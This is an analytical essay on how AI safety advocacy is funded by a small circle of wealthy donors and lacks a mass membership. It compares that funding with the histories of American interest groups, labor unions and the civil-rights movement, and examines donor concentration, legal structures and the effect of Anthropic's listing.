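# AI safety advocacy funded by a few wealthy donors, without a mass membership

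## What is a membership base, and what does AI safety advocacy have in its place?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments, companies and voters to guard against severe harm from artificial intelligence. Its supporters fear that developers will build systems people can no longer control, or that someone will use a powerful system to cause a catastrophe, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Most of the money comes from a few technology fortunes and the foundations that give them away. Few of the organisations have members the way a labor union does. Critics think this means the field mainly represents its donors, while many of its defenders think presenting good arguments to the right decision-makers matters more than having a large membership.

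### Dues and grants

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard professor of government and sociology, uses two organisations in The American Prospect to show how the usual way of founding an American pressure group changed. The older one, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, had more than 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs in 1955. Associations like it got most of their money from dues and from selling newsletters and supplies to their members. The civil-rights lawyer Marian Wright Edelman instead built the Children's Defense Fund between 1968 and 1973 by raising money from large foundations and hiring researchers and lobbyists to work in Washington on behalf of poor children.

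A membership base is the people who have joined an organisation, regularly give it money or time, and will act when its leaders ask. The women's clubs had a membership base, while the Children's Defense Fund had patron funding, which is money from wealthy individuals, foundations, companies or governments instead of members.

Many groups rely on both members and outside donors. For *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (1983), the political scientist Jack Walker surveyed 564 national associations that were open to members, excluding unions. Among what he called citizen groups, which people could join regardless of their job, 89% had needed outside money to get started. In 1980, dues provided 36% of these groups' revenue, and gifts from individuals and foundations provided another 30%. Dues made up 77% of revenue for trade associations and other groups from the profit-making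 sector.

Walker's explanation is that firms in one industry already know each other and can begin on a tiny budget, while a citizen group has to find scattered strangers who share a concern. The citizen group therefore needs staff before it has members to pay for them. People who worry about AI are also scattered strangers, and on Walker's figures it would have been unusual for their organisations to start without patrons.

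### What members supply

Members give an organisation money, people who will act, and a claim to speak for someone. An organisation can have any of these without the others.

The American Association of Retired Persons had more than 33 million members when Skocpol wrote, but only 5 to 10% took part in its chapters, and members did not control its policy. Walker attributes the association's growth to medical insurance, tours and discounts. Someone who joined for the insurance may well disagree with the lobbying, so the membership figure overstates how many people the association speaks for.

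Students for a Democratic Society, a radical American student group of the 1960s, had the reverse problem, with plenty of people but very little money of its own. By 1966 it had over 20,000 dues-paying members and employed more than 300 full-time field workers, but its main income was grants from the United Auto Workers. The union stopped paying as the group moved towards revolutionary politics, and the staff and central office collapsed almost at once.

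A group can also claim to speak for people who are not its members. Poor children cannot vote and could not be expected to pay dues, and Skocpol accepts that a group like Edelman's can give a voice to people who would otherwise have none. AI safety groups make a similar claim on a much larger scale, since the disasters they fear would harm people who have never heard of them. But nobody in that larger public chose these spokespeople or can dismiss them.

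Having people who act is a matter of degree. The political scientist Hahrie Han separates mobilising, which turns out people who already want to do something, from organising, which trains people to lead and to recruit others. A third type of activist, the "lone wolf", does neither and relies on expertise, for example by filing a legal brief. In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (Stepick, Rule and colleagues, 2015), a collection of essays on Han's book, the organiser Joy Cushman describes two situations in which leaders move from mobilising to organising. Either the work outgrows what they can do themselves, or volunteers and money suddenly arrive and they must decide whether to trust the newcomers with it. A group whose grants cover its payroll may never face the first situation, because it can hire staff to do the extra work.

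### What politicians look for in a movement

The sociologist Charles Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, defined a social movement as a sustained campaign of public claims on people in authority. Participants use tools such as associations, marches and petitions, and they put four qualities on display:

- Worthiness: sober behaviour, neat clothing, the presence of clergy or of mothers with children.
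- Unity: matching badges and banners, singing, marching in ranks.
- Numbers: signatures on petitions, messages from constituents, full streets.
- Commitment: turning out in bad weather, resisting repression, making visible sacrifices.

Tilly counts subscriptions among the signs of commitment, so dues are evidence of members' commitment as well as a source of income. Ten thousand people who pay $20 each provide the same budget as one donor who pays $200,000, but only the ten thousand give a legislator reason to think about the next election. They could form a constituency, which is a group of voters organised around an issue. A politician can identify these voters and expects them to remember the issue when they vote.

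Wouters and Walgrave tested Tilly's idea in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed 269 Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration for a more humane asylum procedure, varying the protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment across versions. They then asked the politicians how important the issue was, what position they took, and what they intended to do about it. Numbers and unity affected the answers most. Worthiness had some effect on the politicians' positions, and commitment had some effect on how important they considered the issue. The politicians' existing beliefs also had a large effect. The experiment measured intentions, not votes in parliament.

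Size may also matter less than these results suggest. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, 1,003 local politicians read about imaginary protests. They were most responsive to peaceful protests, while large ones mostly affected only a party's agenda. Politicians who saw the protesters as their own voters reacted differently from the rest, which fits the idea that there is more to a constituency than its size.

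### The American shift from members to managers

The old federations gave many ordinary people practice in politics. Skocpol estimates in an essay in The American Prospect (2004) that the 20 largest needed about 3 to 5% of American adults as officers and committee leaders in 1955. The federations could also help pass laws. Her favourite example is the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for the education of returning soldiers. University presidents and liberal officials at first preferred a much narrower scheme. The American Legion, a veterans' federation, drafted a generous one, and thousands of its local posts lobbied until even conservative members of Congress would vote for it.

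From the 1960s these federations shrank and professionally run groups multiplied. Skocpol gives several reasons. The federal government began to regulate far more of national life, so advocates wanted lawyers and lobbyists close to it. Younger Americans were reluctant to join associations with a history of racial exclusion, and the educated women who had kept many local clubs going took paid jobs. It also became easier to raise money through foundation grants and mass mailings than through small dues from millions of people. Supporters by mail also appealed to professional managers because they gave without "meddling" in the choice of leaders or policy. A Washington Monthly review of Skocpol's book on the subject stresses that liberals themselves drove the change, with money from the Ford Foundation and other philanthropies.

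Skocpol credits the newer groups with real gains in equality, and she does not want to return to the old federations, which were usually racist and kept men and women apart. But she objects that well-educated people now do things for their fellow citizens instead of working with them, as they once did.

The most serious challenge to this account comes from *Replacing Members with Managers* (Edward Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011), which uses decades of entries in a national directory of associations. Groups without members multiplied after the 1960s, but so did membership groups, which stayed between 59 and 69% of the total throughout. In the peace and human-rights fields, more new membership groups formed when there were more memberless groups, which suggests that the two kinds support each other.

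That is good evidence against the idea that staff-run groups crowd out other groups. But Walker and colleagues counted organisations, and left open whether a typical member in the 1990s did anything beyond sending a cheque, which is the larger part of Skocpol's worry. They also found that groups without members had a median budget of about $319,000, compared with $100,000 for groups of individual members.

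AI safety advocacy began after these changes. Its founders adopted a model that American advocates had been using for half a century, and they had no older federation to give up.

### Who does what in AI safety advocacy

Most of the field's organisations fall into one of these types:

- Think tanks and research institutes write policy proposals. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.
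- Fellowships pay for people to start careers in policy or the press. The Tarbell fellowship supports journalists who cover AI.
- Lobbying groups, such as ControlAI, brief legislators and ask them for new laws.
- Election committees spend money to help or defeat candidates. The former congressmen Chris Stewart and Brad Carson set up a network of them, Public First, to back candidates who favour AI safeguards.
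- Grassroots groups mainly recruit ordinary people to act, whoever pays for it. PauseAI, which wants an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI, is one.

The think tanks and lobbying groups mostly practise insider advocacy, meaning they seek influence through briefings, policy drafting, staff placements and lobbying, without mobilising the public. In Han's terms, much of this is lone-wolf work. Donors provide money in place of dues, and salaried specialists do work that volunteers might have done. The groups' claim to be heard rests largely on expertise, including the warnings of eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

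PauseAI's leaders think that without a mass membership, AI safety advocates can persuade politicians and still not get them to act. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing and more or less believes it, but does nothing because none of her constituents have ever raised the subject. They also report that the MEP Saskia Bricmont, at a PauseAI conference in Brussels, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

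The conversation with Bricmont is weak evidence because it is a single case, reported in an appeal for funds. A politician who asks for more public support may also be declining politely. But the argument doesn't depend on that conversation. If legislators respond to signs that voters care, as the Belgian experiments suggest they do to some extent, then a field that sends them mostly experts has less influence than it could. It is harder to say how much less, and da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that many people in AI safety think public opinion has little influence on a decision like this one.

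Their use of Tilly has a weakness. They want a constituency that politicians can "see and count", and they offer supporters tools for registering concern in about a minute. These tools should raise the numbers, but a message that takes a minute to send shows little commitment, and a legislator's staff can probably tell it from one that took more effort.

### The legal forms

American tax law limits what each of these organisations may do. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, and donors can usually deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. It may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. Justin Chung's 2025 guide for Congress, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, sets out the spending limits for charities that choose to have their lobbying measured in dollars. Under these limits, a charity that spends $2 million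 a year can spend $250,000 on lobbying before it owes tax. Only $62,500 of that can go on urging the public to contact legislators, which is the kind of work a membership base is good at.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit. It may also do some election work, as long as this is not what the IRS calls its "primary activity". Labor unions fall under 501(c)(5) and have much the same freedom. Neither type of organisation generally has to name its donors publicly.

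Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, though they may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate their spending with them. They must report their donors, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, the original source of the money can stay hidden, for example when a donor gives through another organisation.

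Many advocates run two legal bodies. Humans in Control, a grassroots group that the researcher Vael Gates founded in January 2026, has a 501(c)(3) arm for public education, volunteer training and local chapters, and a 501(c)(4) arm for dealing with candidates. It is trying to organise in Han's sense, with paid staff training volunteer leaders who then recruit and lead their own teams. It asks for small recurring donations to broaden its donor base and larger multi-year gifts to pay its staff. Its leaders think it is too early to tell whether the volunteers will stay and build teams that keep going without close staff direction.

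## Who pays for AI safety advocacy?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna are by far the largest donors to AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have also given large sums. Employees of AI companies are starting to join them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026, and its founders and staff may now have more to give away than all the earlier donors combined.

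Funders rarely report advocacy spending separately from technical research, so most available totals cover AI safety as a whole. Outsiders have to guess how much of the money paid for advocacy.

### Moskovitz and Tuna

The couple give mainly through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff research causes and choose grantees. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That total also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that most of the money came from the couple's own fortune.

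AI safety used to be a small part of this. A tally in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* puts the organisation's AI safety grants at $336 million for 2017 to 2024, or about 12% of its giving. The growth since then has been steep. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these commitments for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means bringing new people and organisations into the field:

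- 2024: $168 million
- 2025: $351 million
- 2026: on track for more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone

The two sources probably define AI safety differently, since otherwise half of the giving over eight years would have come in the last year. Coefficient Giving also counts grants that will be spent over several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI.

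Some of the earlier money went to insider advocacy or something close to it. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute, who worked on AI in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), almost all of that think tank's funding. It gave the RAND Corporation, another think tank, $5.5 million in the spring of 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and a further $10 million for biosecurity.

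The recipients denied being advocates for their donor. CSET and RAND said funders had no say in their conclusions, and Horizon said it did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their views on long-term risk.

Coefficient now also directs money from other donors. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, Tuna said this came to more than $200 million in 2025. That figure covers every cause, and much of the money may have gone to global health, where Coefficient's fundraising from outside donors has been most visible.

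### Tallinn, Buterin and FTX

Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 and made 89 grants worth roughly $35 million in 2025. Panels of recommenders estimate how much good each applicant would do with extra money, and software turns their estimates into proposed grants. Most of the money goes to reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. Tallinn's published priorities for his giving include political restraints on the industry, such as liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

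The field's two largest regular donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, were both early investors in Anthropic, a company that many of their grantees scrutinise. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in 2021, according to the article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which objects to his also being the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. Moskovitz invested in the same round. He told Politico that he would put any returns back into philanthropy, and Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it.

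In 2021 Buterin made a single gift of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that later organised a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The gift gave FLI about $665 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 together. An organisation with that much money depends much less on its next grant than most of its peers do.

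Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly looked like a third major donor. The FTX Future Fund started to promise grants in 2022, but the exchange collapsed that November. Nonprofits lost money they had been counting on, and some faced demands to return grants they had already received. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Several newer funds distribute money without adding many new sources of it. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and an older effective altruist fund, among others. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on reducing catastrophic risks, more clearly brings in new donors. It directed more than $50 million in 2025, some of it to American policy advocacy that its staff thought other donors were neglecting.

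### Weiss-Blatt's map

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of the groups that warn of AI catastrophe, has made the most detailed attempt to add up their funding. She has spent years documenting these groups and argues that a small circle of donors pays for most of them. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate that this circle, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, had spent more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

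Her October 2026 map puts the total at $2.879 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for $2.034 billion, or 71%. She excludes another $868 million from that total.

Weiss-Blatt reaches these figures by adding together several kinds of money:

- Past grants, which a funder has already awarded.
- Transfers from one organisation to another. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes it on to a think tank, a count of both payments shows $20 million.
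- Recommendations, where an adviser such as Longview tells a donor where to give. The adviser doesn't own the money, and the donor may also appear elsewhere in the count.
- Projected commitments, which are money that a funder expects to award but has not yet awarded.

Each kind of money is worth tracking, but the sum is best read as a rough measure of how much the network has handled or promised. It is not the amount donors have spent or organisations have received.

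Coefficient's own figures suggest that the map's $2 billion total is plausible. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025, plus the $1 billion it expected for 2026, come to around $1.5 billion, and earlier grants could account for the rest. But about half of the $2 billion would be for 2026, and Coefficient had not yet committed some of that money when it published its forecast.

Leaving out a single gift can greatly change the total. Weiss-Blatt's own earlier totals were $500 million and $883 million, depending on the data used. She then pointed out in a post on X that neither included the $665 million gift to FLI, and raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, more than doubling the smaller one.

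Other critics have published much larger figures. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claims that a network centred on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in pledges. The technology blog Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's report of these figures deceptive. There is good reason to distrust the figures as a measure of AI safety funding, since by the group's own count only about $611 million went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations.

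Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated the same $37.8 billion for the charitable pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders, based on the company's value in February 2026. If the number comes from there, the Bull Moose Project has counted pledges to give to any kind of charity as money to campaign for AI regulation.

### How much of the money pays for advocacy?

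Nobody can work out precisely from public records who pays for AI safety advocacy, because the answer depends heavily on what counts as advocacy. The think tank CSET, for example, publishes research, but its experts also testify to Congress. Its $97 million equals more than a quarter of the $336 million in the Longterm Wiki tally, so reclassifying it from "research" to "advocacy" could change the result greatly.

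Some of the money is also hard to trace. Donors to 501(c)(4) organisations can stay anonymous, and individuals can give directly to campaigns without going through a grantmaker. Grant databases will tend to miss both kinds of gift, so they are least complete for the most political spending.

The large grants Coefficient has publicised in 2026 are nearly all for research. Its biggest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Together with the grants to Redwood and Epoch, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into safety work, the total is $308 million, or roughly 30% of what Coefficient expected to commit in the year. These grants may not be typical, because a funder may prefer to publicise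 its research grants.

Coefficient accounts for most of Weiss-Blatt's total, and it describes its AI work mainly as technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Lobbying, campaigning and public persuasion are therefore probably a minority of the $2.879 billion, though a more exact share would be a guess. Quoting the whole sum as a lobby's budget overstates that budget, perhaps by a lot.

### How concentrated is the giving?

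Competition authorities use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. They square each firm's market share and add up the squares. A market with many tiny firms scores close to 0, and a monopoly scores 1. Under the US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

The same index can be calculated for donors. Coefficient's share on Weiss-Blatt's map is 0.71, and 0.71 squared is about 0.50. The index therefore ranges from about 0.50, if the remaining 29% came from thousands of people giving small amounts, to 0.59, if it all came from one other donor.

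Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same concentration. An index of 0.50 is equivalent to two equal donors.

| Estimate | Largest source's share | Lowest possible index | Equivalent number of equal donors, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's map, October 2026 | 71% | 0.50 | 2 |
| The same map with the missing $868 million added | 54% | 0.29 | 3.4 |
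| 80,000 Hours, January 2025 | over 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| US threshold for "highly concentrated" | | 0.18 | 5.6 |

The second row assumes that none of the missing $868 million is Coefficient's. The third uses 80,000 Hours' estimate that one source supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, wants more money to go to this work, and Weiss-Blatt is one of its sharpest critics, yet both find that a single funder provides most of the money.

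A rough count of 2025 funding gives a similar result. Coefficient committed $351 million, Longview directed about $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures gave perhaps $30 million. Several smaller funds together gave about as much as Macroscopic. Coefficient's share is around 70%, although the count may include some money twice and omits private gifts.

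The merger threshold is only a rough comparison, since regulators designed it for companies that might raise prices. An AI safety nonprofit's position is closest to that of a supplier with one big customer, because if Coefficient turns it down, it has few other places to ask for a grant of the same size.

These figures may overstate how concentrated advocacy funding is. Coefficient's largest known grants are for research, while Tallinn lists political restraints on AI among his priorities and FLI has Buterin's money to spend. Anthropic gave $20 million to the election group Public First Action. Coefficient could easily supply 70% of the field's money but a much smaller share of its advocacy budget, and none of these counts separates advocacy from other spending.

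Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. It estimates that outside donors can often find grants there that do two to five times as much good per dollar as the next grant Good Ventures would make. Coefficient was trying to attract donors when it published that estimate, which is a reason for some caution. But if the estimate is even roughly right, good projects are going without money because the main donor can't or won't fund them.

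### Will money from AI companies widen the donor base?

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. One percent of that is roughly what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will also have money to give. When they donate shares, the company adds shares of its own, at a cost to its other shareholders. Weinberg drew attention to this cost before the listing, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

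Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to it if shareholders approve, a stake worth about $75 billion at the listing price. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, but Anthropic says it won't use these shares for lobbying or political giving.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. It plans to put perhaps $250 million of that into what it calls AI resilience, which includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and the safety of AI models.

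Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety, let alone advocacy. Some of the donors care more about global poverty or animals, and at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to a US government savings programme for children. Several of Anthropic's leaders have signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities, but the pledge is not legally binding, as Transformer points out. The amounts depend on the share price. In early 2026, Transformer estimated the co-founders' pledges at about a third of what they were worth at the listing.

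Whether these people widen the donor base depends partly on how one counts them. Suppose that each year Coefficient gives $1 billion, 1,000 Anthropic employees give $1 million each, and nobody else gives anything. If every employee counts as a separate donor, the Herfindahl index falls to 0.25. If the employees count as one block, because they share an employer and an outlook, the index is 0.50, the same as on Weiss-Blatt's map. If they all give their money to Coefficient to distribute, Coefficient makes every funding decision, and an index based on who decides is 1.

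In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026), the journalist Alex Shultz argues that the listing has enriched a bloc of people who are mostly effective altruists or close to it. There is some evidence for this. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. But they are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's staff, and their registration is little evidence of what other employees believe or where they will give.

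Advisers could steer even independent-minded employees towards the same grants. A newly rich engineer with a demanding job has little time to study nonprofits, and Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he has also said that he doesn't expect it to dominate the new giving. He may be right, but that depends on whether the new donors are willing to do their own research or hire someone else to do it.

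TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices, so the budget for scrutiny will fall if the shares do. TNW adds that this is just when the case for scrutiny would be strongest, which is less clear, because a crash might also slow the development of dangerous systems. Even so, having a thousand donors who all own Anthropic shares protects a nonprofit if one of them changes their mind, but hardly at all if Anthropic has a bad year.

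The older donors already had ties to the AI industry, and the new wealth makes those ties much stronger. Moskovitz's fortune comes largely from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops AI models, and both he and Tallinn invested in Anthropic.

Relying on donations from AI company employees also creates a conflict of interest for groups meant to check the companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of that policy and is married to Anthropic's president, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews.

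METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, also refuses gifts from those companies' ordinary employees. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. Transformer found no published policy at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI on gifts from AI company employees. The groups with the strictest rules will therefore still need money from Moskovitz, Tallinn or another donor outside the AI companies.

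The new money will probably bring in more donors, and some of them may pay for things that Coefficient will not. It does much less to bring in donors whose wealth and outlook come from elsewhere. It is also still patron funding, and a thousand rich donors are not in themselves a membership base. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so there will be little evidence before then of which causes they prefer.

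## How did labor, civil-rights and anti-nuclear movements pay their way?

Unions pay most of their costs from dues. The American civil-rights movement relied at first mainly on Black members and churches, and foundations gave on a large scale only after protest had spread. The campaigns against nuclear weapons relied on subscriptions, small gifts and a few rich backers. All of these movements took outside money at some point, so they differ from AI safety more clearly in timing than in the source of their money. In most of these cases, people had already joined or started protesting when large donors took an interest, whereas in AI safety the donors came first.

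### Two views of where movements get their resources

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described what economists call free riding, a problem that every movement has to solve. People have a reason to leave the work and the cost to others if they will benefit either way. When a campaign wins cleaner air, for example, people who did nothing to help breathe it too. If Olson was right, a shared grievance cannot explain a movement by itself, so it makes sense to ask who paid for it.

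McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, argued that movements rise and fall with the money, time and skills they can gather, and gave much less weight to how aggrieved people feel. They thought professional organisations accounted for much of the activism of the 1960s. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin–Madison lecture slides, describes how such organisations work. Paid staff make a career of activism, and their salaries come from grants or from "paper" members, who send money but do not take part or control anything. Other people occasionally attend events the staff organise.

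McCarthy and Zald called people who support a cause without expecting to gain from it "conscience constituents". One example would be a white New Yorker who sent $10 to help desegregate buses in Alabama. Much of AI safety advocacy fits their description of a professional movement, except that its donors usually think they are in danger too.

Other sociologists thought this gave outsiders too much credit. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society describes two versions of the theory, one in which elite sponsors from outside provide money, organisation and tactical leadership, and another in which ordinary people in the movement supply what it needs. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, reviewed the dispute and concluded that how far people can mobilise depends most on how organised they already are. Workers in one factory or worshippers in one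 church, for example, already know each other, have leaders and meet regularly.

If sponsors start movements, grants should come before protests, but if movements start with their own people's resources, protests should come first and attract the grants.

Jack Walker's survey of American associations found that 89% of citizen groups had started with outside money, which seems to support the view that sponsors were important. The table shows the share of citizen groups that received start-up money from each source. A group could have more than one source.

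| Source of start-up money | Groups founded by 1945 | Groups founded 1946–1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 66% | 68% |
| Foundations | 17% | 39% |
| Other associations | 6% | 23% |
| Government | 9% | 10% |

Individuals were by far the most common early backers in both periods, although the column for the earlier period covers only 35 groups. They also took more risks than institutions. Among the groups with government support, 70% received it only after they were running, compared with 36% of those with support from individuals. Groups also tended to keep receiving money from the kind of patron that first funded them. A cause that starts with money from a few rich individuals and is still taking it years later is therefore quite ordinary by the standards of American citizen groups.

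But the survey probably overstates how many groups begin this way. Walker could question only groups that still existed in 1980, and groups without patrons may have closed sooner. Walker also studied national associations, many of which had little to do with protest. A movement can begin in churches and on campuses and only later produce national organisations that need grants.

### Labor

In the United States, employers typically deduct union members' dues from their wages and send them to the union, where the local branch and the national office share the money. Members therefore rarely have to remember to pay.

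Olson thought compulsion explained much of the unions' success. In a closed shop the employer hired only union members, so workers couldn't get the union's wage gains without paying dues. Walker agreed, and expected membership to fall sharply if unions lost compulsory dues and payroll deduction. Congress banned the closed shop in 1947. Unions could still negotiate contracts that required workers to pay once hired, but about half the states now forbid those too.

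Union dues can raise very large sums. In 2014 the United Auto Workers (UAW) raised its dues for most members from two hours' pay a month to two and a half. At the new rate, a member earning $30 an hour would pay $75 a month, or $900 a year. If 390,000 people each paid that much, the total would match the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The UAW had roughly that many members in the early 2020s, although many of them earned less than $30 an hour.

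No single person can take away a union's income from dues, but that income depends on employment, so a union can lose money quickly when factories close. Compulsory dues are also weaker evidence of commitment than voluntary ones, because some of the people who pay would rather not.

A business association can have thousands of dues-paying members and still depend on a few large patrons. Walker cites an estimate that 5% of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers paid about half its costs in the 1940s. In 1981 the US Chamber of Commerce charged members from $100 to more than $75,000, and the corporations that paid the most dominated its board. Union dues spread the cost much more evenly because they are usually based on wages.

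Unions were also patrons. Besides the UAW's grants to Students for a Democratic Society, Walker mentions union support for the National Council of Senior Citizens and the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights. For these groups this was patron funding, but the money came from workers, who could vote the unions' leaders out.

Labor also had wealthy backers. The most important for this history was the Garland Fund, a small left-wing foundation of the 1920s and 1930s that gave top priority to projects within the labor movement. The legal historian John Fabian Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, credits the circle around the Fund with a large influence on American unions. Brookwood Labor College, which belonged to that circle, helped develop nonviolent protest and the system of collective bargaining that the union leader Sidney Hillman championed. Philanthropy therefore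 helped pay for some of labor's ideas and training, though unions funded their everyday work through dues.

More money did not guarantee success. Two organisations tried to unionise California's farm workers between 1959 and 1966, and the one with fewer resources, Cesar Chavez's United Farm Workers, succeeded. In a study included in *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list on movement organisations, Marshall Ganz credits the winners' leaders with better information, stronger motivation and a greater ability to work out new tactics. The study compares only two unions, and Ganz had worked for the winning one, but the case counts against any theory that predicts a movement's success from its budget.

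### Members and collection plates in the civil-rights movement

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) began in 1909 and ten years later had about 90,000 members and more than 300 branches. It raised money mainly from those members, according to the political scientist Megan Ming Francis in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019). Before 1922 no foundation had supported it and nobody had given it $1,000 or more, because wealthy donors thought it too radical. The National Urban League, a more cautious organisation, had grants from five foundations, including Rockefeller and Carnegie.

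With this income, the NAACP campaigned against lynching and persuaded the House of Representatives to pass a bill against it, though the bill died in the Senate. In 1923 it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, a case about twelve Black men whom an Arkansas court had sentenced to death. The Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob was not fair.

But the members could not pay for many cases like that one. In early 1923 the NAACP's leaders wanted a legal defence fund of $25,000 to $50,000. By 1924 the fund had grown from $120 to $1,068.

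The protests of the 1950s relied more on churches. Sociologist Aldon Morris, who studied how Southern Black communities organised them, gives some of the best evidence that a poor community can finance its own movement. In a typical Southern city, about 75% of Black men worked in unskilled jobs and 70% of Black women were domestic servants or did other low-paid service work. Fincke's *Inspiration from Fundraising History* draws on Morris's research to describe how such communities raised money.

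- **Baton Rouge, 1953.** Black residents boycotted the city's buses and organised car pools to get people to work. Collections in churches and at nightly mass meetings paid for petrol, tyres, batteries and bodyguards.
- **Birmingham, 1956 to about 1959.** The local movement raised about $50,000 in three years and spent most of it on court cases. Its leader, Fred Shuttlesworth, doubted that more than $8,000 had come from outside the city, which would be 16%.
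- **Shreveport.** Ministers used sermons and old spirituals to hint at the cause, and worshippers put extra money on the plate. Employers could not trace a gift made this way, which mattered because open supporters could lose their jobs.

The Montgomery bus boycott lasted from December 1955 to December 1956, according to Stanford University's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*, and the organisers had to run a substitute transport system the whole time. The Equal Justice Initiative describes mass meetings twice a week in the early months, at churches across the city. Collections at the meetings remained central throughout the boycott, but large sums also came from elsewhere, especially the North.

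Most of the outside money for the Montgomery bus boycott came from Black churches, organisations and individuals in the North, many of whom had relatives in the South. Morris therefore rejects some writers' conclusion that white Northern liberals made the boycott possible. The Black donors lived outside Montgomery but belonged to the community whose rights were at stake, so putting their gifts in the same category as a Rockefeller grant exaggerates how much the movement depended on elites.

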